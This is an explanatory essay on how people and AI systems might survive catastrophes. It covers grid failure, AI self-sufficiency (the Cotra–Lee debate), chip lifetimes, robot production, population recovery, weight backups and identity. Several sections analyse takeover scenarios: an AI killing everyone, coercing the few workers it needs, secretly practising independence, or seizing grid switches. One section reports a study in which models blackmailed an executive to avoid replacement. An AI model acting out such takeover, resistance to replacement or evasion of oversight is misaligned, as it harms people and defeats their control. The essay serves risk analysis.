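People have the advantage in the first few weeks of a blackout. A digital agent can do nothing without power, while most people can still walk, talk, repair things and fetch water. In a conflict, that might give them enough time to seize a data centre or destroy its disks. The advantage reverses if the blackout lasts for many months, because the people who die can't be brought back, while an agent can be restarted from its weights. The agent still depends entirely on somebody else to restore the power and restart it.

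How many people would die if a whole country lost power is very uncertain. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths from all the storm's effects in roughly the first five months, or about 0.09% of the population. But Puerto Rico received food, fuel and generators from the mainland, and a country might not get such help if all of it lost power. In 2008 William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic pulses, told Congress that a fictional scenario in which about 90% of Americans die was in the correct range. That is about a thousand times the rate in Puerto Rico, and it was an informed guess because, as Graham said, there was no experience of such a collapse in a country of 300 million.

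Part of this range comes from what else would fail. People can live without electricity. Roughly 700 million still do, and nearly everyone did before 1880. City dwellers need it because their water, food and medicine depend on electric pumps, refrigerators and factories. A worldwide blackout would kill many people in cities and far fewer in villages that have their own wells and fields. Only the few digital agents that run on machines with their own power supply could keep running.

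A power cut can also affect one side more than the other. Large data centres often have their own substations, so a grid operator can disconnect a data centre and keep supplying the surrounding city. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires many new large data centres to accept this in an emergency, to prevent wider blackouts. As long as people control the switches, they can turn off most data centres with much less harm to themselves than a regional blackout would cause. An AI that controlled the switches could instead cut off a city and keep its own servers running.

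Developers are also building gas-fired power stations next to data centres, mainly because connecting to the grid takes so long. The IEA expects these stations to provide 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. The world's data centres would then use about 108 gigawatts on average, so the stations could meet at most a quarter of that demand. On-site power would make data centres harder to switch off from outside, but gas supplies can fail along with the grid. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, wells froze and blackouts cut power to gas equipment, which reduced the supply of gas to power stations and worsened the electricity shortage.

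## Whether AI could keep itself running without people

People staff the power stations, grids and chip factories that digital agents depend on. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers when AI might stop needing those people. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

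This is more demanding than RAND's requirement that an AI be able to keep operating without people. To keep running, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything that broke. To grow, they could first rewrite their software to fit more copies on the same chips. They would then have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build more power stations. Over longer periods, they would also have to cope with pollution from their factories.

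Under this definition, an AI must already have the machines it needs, as well as the skill to use them. An AI might know how to run a power station with robots, but if people were still doing the work when they died, the robots would not be there. Cotra is happy with this requirement. She expects AI companies and chip factories to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to.

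She also suggests weaker milestones, based on how many people a population of AI systems needs and how skilled those people have to be. An AI with enough knowledge could direct unskilled workers through earpieces and watch their work on head-mounted cameras. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI needs tens of millions of people. She wants someone to work out the real number and track it. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to coerce or recruit all of them, and would no longer need anyone else.

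Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, later added three milestones based on what would happen to output if people stopped working. At "adequacy", machines can produce at least something without people. Farming has not reached this point, because combine harvesters greatly increase yields but cannot run without people. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow production more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed up production. Cotra thinks AI research is already very close to adequacy, and expects chip and power production to reach it later.

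### If everyone died tomorrow

Electricity grids would probably fail first. Power supply has to match demand at every moment, and although automatic controls make the small adjustments, people bring in fuel, repair faults and decide which power stations run. On 28 April 2025 the grid in mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds while its operators were at work, and engineers needed until the next morning to restore nearly all of it. Without people, most grids would go down within hours or days, and nobody would restart them. Backup generators would add only a few days, so nearly every AI instance would probably stop within about a week.

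A few power stations might run for several weeks without people. Hydroelectric dams need no fuel deliveries, and a data centre connected to one could continue until a fault stopped the turbines. Nuclear reactors hold enough fuel for a year or more, but most shut down automatically if they lose their connection to the grid. Most solar installations also switch themselves off when the grid fails, and somebody would have to rewire them to keep the power on. An AI that controlled the grid could gain some time by disconnecting empty cities and relying on the steadiest power stations, but it would need robots to replace a worn pump.

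Over the following years, roofs would leak, pumps would seize and dust would clog fans. A moderately skilled robot could fix many of these problems with parts from other buildings. New AI chips would be much harder to get, because making them would require restarting the chip industry.

### How long the chips would last

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of AI, puts the lifetime of an AI chip at about five to seven years. Suppose the average is six years and chips fail at random, so that an old chip is no more likely to fail next month than a new one. The fraction still working after t years is then:

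e^(−t/6)

This gives 19% after 10 years and 4% after 20. Half the chips would have failed after about 4.2 years.

The formula assumes that the chips run all the time, fail independently and never work again after failing. It also leaves out ageing. If a chip's risk of failure instead rises with the square of its age, and the average life is still six years, 91% of chips survive the first three years, compared with 61% if the risk stays constant. But only 4% survive 10 years, and out of ten million chips, probably none survive 20.

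Failure records from large training clusters at first appear to support the six-year average. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters, cites the training of Meta's model Llama 3 405B. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 chips, or about one for every 5.8 years of chip use. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a newer cluster of 504 chips, or about one for every 4.5 years of chip use.

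However, most of these events probably did not destroy a chip. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures produced error codes for which the normal remedy is to restart the program, reset the chip or reboot the machine. Just three of the 63 machines also accounted for more than half of the times operators left a machine out of a training run. So the close match with six years is largely a coincidence.

Titan, a supercomputer that ran in Tennessee until 2019, provides longer records. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses nearly seven years of data on how long 19,319 of Titan's graphics chips lasted before their first failure. About 22% failed, 3,093 with a serious memory error and 1,127 by losing contact with their computer. If every chip ran for six years and the failure rate was constant, that implies an average life of about 24 years. With an average life of six years, about 63% would have failed.

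The 24-year figure is a rough estimate. Some of the chips ran for less than six years, which would make the true figure lower, but a memory error does not always ruin a chip, which would make it higher. Titan's chips used about 235 watts each, while the newest AI chips use 1,000 or more. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* found that reliability depended on how well the machine got rid of heat, so newer chips might wear out sooner.

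Evidence about how long current AI chips last is mostly anecdotal. The software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use. He also notes that the head of AWS said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chips, which came out in 2020. Neither company said how many individual chips had failed. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports a claim that heavily used chips last only one to three years, but the website could not verify who had made it.

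Companies also replace chips that still work. An estimate in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) puts the physical life of AI chips at five to ten years but their economic life at only three to five, because newer chips do more for the same money. An AI that could not get new chips would have reason to use the old ones until they broke.

The table shows how much depends on the average. All three rows assume random failure.

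| Average life of a chip | Still working after 10 years | Still working after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 6 years | 19% | 4% |
| 24 years | 66% | 43% |

An AI could make its chips last longer by running them cooler, or by keeping most of them switched off as spares. Ten million chips with an average life of six years provide 60 million years of use in total. If stored chips did not age, that would keep 600,000 running for a century. Chips corrode slowly in storage, so this is an upper limit.

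Training a new model would be harder than running an existing one, because a training run usually needs all its chips to work at the same time. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, with 100,000 network links that each last five years on average, the first link would fail after about 26 minutes. An instance that answers questions needs far fewer chips, and a failure elsewhere in the building need not affect it.

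### Whether killing everyone would doom the AI

In *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, AI Impacts argues that both sides can lose a conflict between humans and AI. ("TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on a very large scale.) If everyone died while society was still much as it is now, the AI would lose the people who run the grid and make its chips, and would probably stop working too. AI Impacts was responding to Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a highly capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second.

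A very intelligent AI might learn to do all this work itself. AI Impacts accepts that, but thinks the AI could not be confident in its ability without trying. Most people's hands are physically capable of a trade, yet they still need years of practice to learn one. An AI that killed everyone first would be risking its future on skills it had never tested.

An AI could practise keeping itself running beforehand, but people would probably notice. AI Impacts thinks it is much easier to see that an AI is making chips or maintaining its own grid than to tell whether it is lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or enslave the people who already have the skills. But it would need all the relevant people, who live in many countries, and AI Impacts thinks getting them all to cooperate would be significantly harder than winning over a small group the AI had chosen itself.

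Another objection is that the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that people usually expect AI to seek power because it has long-term goals, and an AI with such goals would need to survive to pursue them. An AI without such goals would have less reason to avoid destroying itself, but also less reason to seize the world's resources and kill people. AI Impacts concedes that an AI might still kill people and destroy itself, since some people commit murder and then suicide.

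A commenter on the AI Impacts post said it overstated the difficulties because it didn't consider how an AI would try to solve them. The commenter suggested asking what a person with the influence people might soon give AI, such as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company, could do to help an AI survive without humans. Other readers thought that an AI able to kill everyone at once would already have made itself independent of people, or that it would keep some people alive to work for it, perhaps for generations.

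If AI still needs people to maintain it, a cautious AI has a good reason not to kill everyone yet, but that need protects people less from a careless one. One reader imagined an AI that seizes computers and power supplies without thinking far ahead, does enormous damage, and discovers only later that nobody is left to do the maintenance.

The reply about practising in secret also becomes weaker as people automate more of the economy. If companies ask AI systems to run chip factories and power stations, those systems can learn the necessary skills openly, as part of their ordinary work. Watching for suspicious chip-making would then help little.

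### Starting again with salvaged parts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI might need very little equipment to start with. He imagines that everyone has died, leaving an AI as capable as a brilliant human scientist. It runs on one chip with its own solar panel and controls two robots. The robots build more robots from spare parts and collect more chips and panels, each set of which can run another copy of the AI. Solar panels last about 30 years, and Byrnes thinks chips could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust.

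The AI would eventually have to make new chips, but Byrnes argues that it could do so in simpler factories than today's, which are complicated partly because their chips have to be cheap. Machines that use a beam of electrons to draw very fine patterns on silicon can be much simpler than ASML's lithography machines. They are too slow for mass production, but an AI with no competitors could fill huge buildings with them.

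One critic replied that power stations would break down within weeks. After Byrnes pointed out that the solar panels did not need the grid, the critic agreed that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly. A harder objection to answer is that a robot made of scrap might be less precise and less reliable than the robot that built it, and the original robots would wear out as they worked.

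The robots multiply only if each one builds, on average, more than one working robot before it breaks. Suppose a robot lasts eight months on average and needs six months to build another. Each robot then builds about 1.3 others, and their number grows. If building one takes ten months, each builds 0.8, and they die out. If every generation is a little worse than the last, even a population that grows at first could eventually shrink.

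The AI also needs enough computing power to control its robots. Ten million salvaged chips could run ten million robots if each robot needed one chip, but only 1,000 if each needed 10,000. Byrnes expects human-level intelligence to need fairly little computing power, but the largest current models need several top-end chips to run a single copy.

Byrnes's scenario weakens the claim that an AI would need today's whole economy to survive. But the scenario still depends on robots good enough to do delicate repairs and on an AI that can relearn chip-making before its salvaged chips run out. An AI would do better to wait until it had more robots if it could wait safely, but it might take the risk anyway if it expected people to shut it down.

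### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In the Asterisk debate, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Lee bases this partly on his reporting about self-driving cars and delivery robots. He once visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases about ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long the rest would take.

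Cotra and Lee disagree first about why humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the software controlling them, which is improving fast. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Dancing looks more impressive than this but is easier for a robot. Asterisk's Clara Collier mentions that robots might make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars add radar and laser scanners to their cameras.

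Lee is just as concerned about repairs. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and break after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals small injuries. He thinks that for most jobs it will be cheaper to use a simple robot for 95–99% of the work and pay a person to do the rest. Such a system could grow very large and still need people in every part of it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining jobs too, just as language models took over many kinds of writing and programming at about the same time.

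The two also differ over tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs. If chips last six years on average, an AI that took 20 years to relearn this would have about 4% of its chips left.

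Cotra gives two reasons why an AI might not face that problem. First, chip factories are short of trained staff, so companies will have a financial reason to train AI on these jobs while the experts are still there. Second, a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would make existing factories much more productive, because he thinks they have already automated most routine work, but he agrees that being able to build more factories would be profitable.

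Cotra and Lee perhaps disagree most about how many people an AI population would need. Cotra can imagine one that depends on millions of robots and only a few thousand people. Lee thinks that in the near term it would need something more like tens of millions of people, though he is unsure of the figure. If a machine in a Chilean mine needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Loggers and workers who climb poles to replace cables also have to be on site. Even after someone builds a robot with all the necessary abilities, Lee expects that making 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones will take 10 to 20 years.

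Cotra also considers routes to self-sufficiency that need few humanoid robots. A superintelligent AI might design tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves, and she doesn't think anyone can show that the probability of this is very low. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to become self-sufficient, but thinks developing it could take decades.

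Neither forecast comes from a detailed model. Lee's examples are good evidence that robots spread slowly under ordinary commercial conditions, with human engineers improving them. They are weaker evidence about the period Cotra expects, in which AI does most of the engineering.

### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tries to estimate how fast such a period could go. The paper, which Forethought calls a rough note, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Forethought guesses that this could double each worker's output, triple output again through better-run companies, and double it once more as people who had lost office jobs moved into manual work, for a total increase of roughly tenfold. AI would still need people at this stage, but it could already be making most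 of the decisions.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Forethought estimates their number could at first double in about a year. One of its calculations uses US manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half the value of its factories and machines. If the industry put all its output into more factories and machines, it would double in about two years, and Forethought thinks AI management could shorten this.

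The other calculation is for a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it worked day and night, and as well as the best workers, it might do six times as much as an American manual worker, who earns about $40,000 a year. That work would be worth $240,000 a year, so the robot would pay for itself in five months. The expense of building new factories quickly lengthens the estimate to one or two years, but cheap AI labour shortens it to about one.

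Doubling would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In the third stage, very small machines might double in days or weeks. Forethought bases this on fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. But nobody has built a machine that reproduces like an animal.

Suppose the second stage starts with 100,000 capable robots and an AI population needs 50 million. The number of robots must double about nine times, which takes about nine years if it doubles every year. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, it takes just over five years. Both periods begin only once robots can do all the work of making robots, including mining the materials.

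Robots can't yet keep AI running without people, but robot production is growing fast. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Counts for the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone had shipped more than 30,000. 廖 (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that the head of another industry body put the Chinese figure above 40,000. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot, a large manufacturer, had built 20,000 in total by September.

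Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. That rise is now happening, but Denain and Rivière wrote in April that most humanoids could not do much useful work and that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Some factories have since begun using them on trial production lines. Such sales are weak evidence about whether robots can replace the people who maintain a power station.

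If robots did become widely useful, factories and parts would limit how fast companies could make them. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision gears for the joints, and the current supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the expansion, so AI management or robot labour could make it faster.

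The number of robots at work would depend on how long each one lasts. Once production is steady, it equals the number made each year multiplied by their average working life in years. Ten million robots a year, each lasting five years, would give an AI 50 million workers, about as many as Cotra's guess of tens of millions. If each robot broke after a week, as in one of Lee's examples, and nobody repaired it, fewer than 200,000 would be working at any time.

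## Regrowing a population and restoring a backup

According to Forethought, robots could one day double their numbers every year. People reproduce far more slowly, and a population that lost nearly everyone would need centuries to regrow. An operator can copy a model's weights in minutes, but getting the model running again can take much longer.

### Centuries of births

A population that grows at a steady rate r multiplies by e^(rt) in t years. The time it needs to grow by a factor F is therefore:

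t = ln(F) / r

If a pandemic left 800,000 people alive, the population would have to grow 10,000-fold to reach eight billion again. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so this would take about 920 years at 1% growth a year, or 307 years at 3%. If only 3,000 people survived, it would take about 1,480 years at 1% and 490 years at 3%.

These rates imply large families. If mothers are 28 years old on average when their children are born, each woman needs about 2e^(28r) children who survive to have children, where r is the annual growth rate. That is 2.6 children at 1% growth and 4.6 at 3%. Without modern medicine, if half of all children died before they could reproduce, each woman would have to give birth to about 5.3 children for 1% growth and 9.3 for 3%. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* estimates that Neolithic women had four to six children on average, and that at least half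 of the children died before they could reproduce.

The Hutterites, a North American religious community that rejected birth control, had more children per woman than almost any other population. *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* puts their average at around ten children per married woman among those born up to the early 1900s. In the 1870s, 443 Hutterites settled in communal colonies in what is now South Dakota, and by 1990 the colonies had 31,521 people. That is average growth of 3.7% a year, which doubles a population every 19 years. Unlike survivors of a global catastrophe, though, the Hutterites could call a doctor and sell their crops to outsiders.

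Europe's recovery from the Black Death was much slower. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *Pandemics and Cities*, estimate that the plague killed 40% of Europeans between 1347 and 1352, and that cities took up to two centuries on average to regain their earlier populations. A city that lost 40% of its people would need to grow by only 0.255% a year to recover in 200 years. Some of the cities' growth came from migration, so this rate doesn't measure births alone. Europe's population as a whole began to recover only in the late 15th century.

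The survivors of the Black Death had some advantages. As Jedwab and colleagues point out in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (2020), the disease killed people but left buildings, tools, livestock and land untouched, and wages rose. But plague kept returning until the early 18th century. A nuclear war would destroy much of the equipment as well as kill people.

| Population | Growth per year | Time to grow 10,000-fold at that rate |
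|---|---|---|
| !Kung foragers in southern Africa | 0.17% | 5,400 years |
| European cities after the Black Death | 0.255% | 3,600 years |
| Hadza foragers in Tanzania | 1.38% | 670 years |
| The whole world at its fastest, in the 1960s | about 2.1% | 440 years |
| Hutterites, 1874–1990 | 3.7% | 250 years |

The figures for the !Kung and the Hadza come from *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*. Both groups had a life expectancy at birth of about 34 years, so the difference between them comes mainly from the number of births. The study also says that foragers cannot keep growing by more than 1% a year for long, and cites a proposal that early human populations alternated between growth and frequent crashes. Nine centuries of 1% annual growth would therefore be unusual for a population without modern technology.

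Fast growth also takes labour, because children need years of care before they can do adult work. If everyone lived to exactly 70, children under 15 would make up 21% of a population of constant size, but 46% of one growing at 3.7% a year. Simple jobs take little time to learn after childhood. According to *Protocol*, the plan for an influenza study in Hutterite colonies, schooling there generally ends at 15, and young men then serve as apprentices for about two years. Training a surgeon takes closer to 30 years from birth and requires living teachers.

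### How small a group can be

In conservation biology, a minimum viable population is the smallest one likely to last. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* defines it as one with a 99% chance of surviving for 100 years. The best-known rule of thumb, from 1980, is that a species needs an effective population of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term, and at least 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt in the long term. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, mentions a proposal to double both numbers, though other researchers think the original ones are sufficient.

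A population's effective size is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and equal chances of having children, that would lose genetic variety at the same rate. It is usually smaller than the headcount, because some individuals have no children and others have many. A population with effective size N loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variety each generation, which is 1% when N is 50 and 0.1% when N is 500. If a human group's effective size were a third of its headcount, it would need 150 people to meet the rule's short-term threshold and 1,500 to meet the long-term one. The few thousand survivors that Vermeer thinks could revive the species would meet both thresholds if they could find each other.

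Small groups are also more vulnerable to chance. If a group has only five births in a year, the odds that all the babies are the same sex are 1 in 16. *Machine‐Learning Models Trained on Genomic Summary Statistics Assess Extinction Risk* simulated non-human populations after a crash, and most of those that died out had few survivors of the crash, few young per female, or both. Humans have few young compared with most animals, so a small human group is less able to withstand bad luck.

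A group can lose skills long before it dies out. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people in a small Inuit community in north-west Greenland. The survivors didn't know how to make kayaks or bows, and the community went without them for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught people to make them again. After a global catastrophe, there might be no other group to reteach lost skills.

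Rare skills are the most likely to be lost. Suppose, for example, that one person in 100,000 knows how to run a particular type of chemical plant. A random group of 800,000 survivors would include about eight of these people, but a group of 3,000 would have only a 3% chance of including even one. Books would help if people could still read them and had the time. But a group that spends all day growing food cannot support many specialists, so it might also lose skills it had at the start.

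### Copying the weights

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupy one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 billion bits a second can move them in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If every computer with a copy keeps sending copies to new computers, one at a time over similar links, the number of copies doubles every 13 minutes and passes 10,000 after 14 doublings, in just over three hours.

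In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such copying could compress population changes that take people centuries into part of one lifetime, provided hardware is available. That condition makes the comparison with human births misleading, because a newborn has its own brain while a copy of the weights needs a computer that already exists. Nvidia's DGX B200 has 1,440 gigabytes of memory on its eight chips, enough for one copy of this model and the working memory of many instances. Running 10,000 separate copies would take 10,000 such servers. If a disaster destroyed the servers and the chip factories, nobody could run the weights until both were rebuilt.

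A backup also lacks anything that happened after the last save. If an agent saves its working memory every hour, a sudden failure destroys half an hour of work on average.

The operator needs the right software to load the weights, and the decryption key if the developer encrypted them. Losing every copy of the key is as bad as losing the weights. The storage also decays. Manufacturers say magnetic tape lasts about 30 years in good conditions. Solid-state drives can lose data much sooner without power, and the industry standard for heavily used data-centre drives requires them to retain data for only three months at 40 °C. If a backup had to last the 920 years that humanity might need to regrow, someone would have to copy it to new tape about 30 times and keep a machine that could read it.

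### The Daejeon fire

On 26 September 2025, contractors were moving lithium-ion batteries from a server room to the basement of South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon when one caught fire. The move was a precaution, because a battery fire had disabled a private data centre three years earlier. The fire destroyed one server room, and staff shut down all the others. According to South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (2026), this stopped all 709 government systems in the building, and the last of them came back after 95 days.

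The fire directly destroyed 96 systems, including G-Drive, where civil servants stored their working files. G-Drive held 858 terabytes, had 125,000 users and had no backup, according to *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* in Asia Business Daily. The Ministry of Personnel Management had reportedly kept all its work there. Officials believed that the government's final reports had survived in a separate document system, but drafts and notes were gone.

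A 10-gigabit link could have sent G-Drive's 858 terabytes to another city in about eight days. Officials said that the system's large size and slow storage had made an outside copy impossible, but even at a tenth of that speed, a first copy would have taken 80 days, and G-Drive had been running for years. Later copies could have included only the files that had changed.

Most of the 709 systems did not lose their data, yet many still took weeks to return. Engineers distinguish a backup, which is only a stored copy, from disaster recovery, which also includes a plan and the means to get a service running again. With server disaster recovery, a second server elsewhere is ready to take over. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 systems counted at the time had this, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did. It also reports that 352 systems had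 remote backups, so storing data was much more common than preparing to use it. Staff told the committee that restoring backups by hand and buying new equipment had taken much of the time.

South Korea's health insurance agency gave the committee its targets for recovering from a disaster. It aims to switch to a mirrored site in one second and to a site with equipment on standby in three hours. If it has only a backup stored elsewhere, it allows four weeks or more. If restoring a model took that long, the 13 minutes needed to copy its weights would be a tiny part of the total.

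State auditors reported in September 2026 that the centre had set no target recovery times, and that after the fire it began recovery with the most damaged rooms instead of the most important systems (Financial News, *BAI*, 2026). Of the 58 systems with the highest priority, 12 took more than three weeks to restore. The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, nearly six times the centre's own estimate (The Korea Times, *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*, 2026). They also said poor backup and recovery arrangements had made the damage worse (김, *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*, 2026). The government now plans disaster recovery for 97 major systems by 2028 and will close the Daejeon centre in 2030 (한, *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*, 2026).

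Backups can also fail when somebody needs them. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores programmers' code, accidentally deleted most of its main database. The company had five ways of backing up or duplicating its data, and found that none of them worked properly. It recovered most of the database only because an engineer had happened to make a copy six hours earlier. To guard against such failures, South Korea's nuclear power company cuts the power to its own headquarters without warning and checks that its backup site can take over.

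### Few copies in guarded places

More copies protect the weights from destruction but make theft more likely. Suppose each copy has an independent 5% chance of destruction in a given year and a 1% chance of theft. If the developer keeps three copies instead of one, the chance of losing them all falls from 5% to about 0.01%, but the chance of at least one theft rises from 1% to about 3%.

Developers of the most capable models worry a great deal about theft. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND recommended that developers keep all copies of the model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. In 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. If the limit were 10 million bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days to copy out, which would give security staff time to notice.

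These precautions make a leading model easier to eliminate than the ease of copying suggests. An attacker who knew where all the copies were might have to destroy only a few. A model whose weights anyone can download is much harder to eliminate, because thousands of people may have copies and nobody has a list of them.

Having a backup also doesn't guarantee that an AI system will be restored. An operator who shut it down because it was dangerous will probably leave it off. An aligned AI that defends people might be hard to restart if an attacker had captured or killed everyone who held the keys.

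### Whether a restored copy is the same agent

Regrowing the human population to eight billion would produce new people without bringing back those who died. Restoring an AI agent from a backup seems closer to bringing back an individual. Whether the restored agent is the same individual depends on what counts as survival, which the philosopher Derek Parfit examined in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

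Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica remembers stepping into the machine and feels that it is the same person. In another version, the scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages their heart, so they will die within days. Before then, they can talk to the replica on Mars. Many people who would accept the first trip find no comfort in having a replica in the second, even though it is just as exact a copy.

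Parfit's main argument uses a different case, in which surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a new body and both patients wake up with his memories and character. He can't be the same person as both of them, because they are two different people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. But if only one half had survived, most people would agree that he had survived. Parfit concluded that a double success cannot be as bad as death, so identity cannot be what matters.

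Parfit thought that what matters in survival is Relation R, which consists of direct psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, and overlapping chains of these connections over time. He thought any cause of this relation would do, including a machine. The philosopher Eric Olson and others hold instead that a person is a living animal, so the traveller dies on Earth and the replica is someone new.

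That objection has less force for software, which has no body to lose. If Parfit is right, what matters is how much of the agent's psychology the save contains. An instance restored with its working memory from an hour ago is like someone who has forgotten the last hour. A fresh instance started from the weights has the same knowledge and character but none of the earlier instance's memories, so the psychological connection between them is much weaker. If an operator restores the same save twice, the result resembles Parfit's divided man.

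*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2022) recommends storing enough information to reconstruct advanced AI systems later, and preferably the full state of each instance when it ends, which the weights alone do not capture. The recommendation rests on the possibility that some AI systems' interests matter morally, which remains unsettled. Parfit's argument also assumes a subject who can care about surviving, and it does not show that current models can.

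### Caring about goals and caring about continuing

An AI that wants only to cure a disease could resist being shut down without caring about survival for its own sake. If a copy or even a different system would do the work equally well, the AI has no reason to prefer doing it itself. Another AI might want its own memories and experiences to continue, so it would have something to lose even if its replacement cured the disease sooner.

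Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models a fictional scenario in which a company planned to replace them and they could blackmail an executive to prevent it. When the researchers told the models that the replacement would share their goals, blackmail became much less common but did not stop. That fits a concern for their goals better than a concern for continuing to run. The remaining cases are hard to interpret, because some models reasoned as though the replacement had different goals despite being told otherwise. The models may also have been acting out the kind of story the scenario suggested.

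The difference affects what an opponent can threaten. If 1,000 instances share a goal and 999 are destroyed, the group loses only the work those 999 would have done, and each instance should be willing to sacrifice itself if that helps the others. Threatening a single instance would therefore achieve almost nothing. An opponent would have to threaten the goal itself, for example by destroying the hardware or retraining every copy to want something else. Retraining might destroy the agent in the sense it cares about, even if all its servers kept running.

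An agent that cares about its own continuity is easier to threaten, and a backup reassures it only if it regards the restored copy as itself. If it identifies with a single conversation, it could end within minutes when a user closes a window, so it would be far more fragile than a healthy person. Its copies might also become rivals, since each would want to be the one that continues.

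## Protecting people where they live

Nobody can restore a dead person from a backup, so people have to survive a catastrophe the first time. Hardening means protecting them where they already are, for example with masks, filtered air or shelters. Most hardening measures work against only a few dangers, and some that would save a few thousand people are far too expensive for eight billion. To compare them, we need to know what each protects against, how many people it covers, how long it lasts and what it costs.

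Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads work on biological risks at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), set out a plan on the 80,000 Hours podcast for surviving an engineered pandemic or mirror bacteria. Under the plan, protective equipment, clean buildings and early detection would keep people alive and essential services running while scientists developed a vaccine or drug.

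### Masks and clean air

An elastomeric respirator is a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. It seals against the face and blocks about 99% of particles. Snyder-Beattie says one set of filters lasts six months and the mask keeps for 20 years in storage. Some models also filter the air people breathe out. If two people wear these, particles from one have to pass through both masks to reach the other, and only about one in 10,000 does. *The Four Pillars*, a written version of the plan, suggests this might stop any disease that spreads between people through the air, because a person can breathe out only so many particles.

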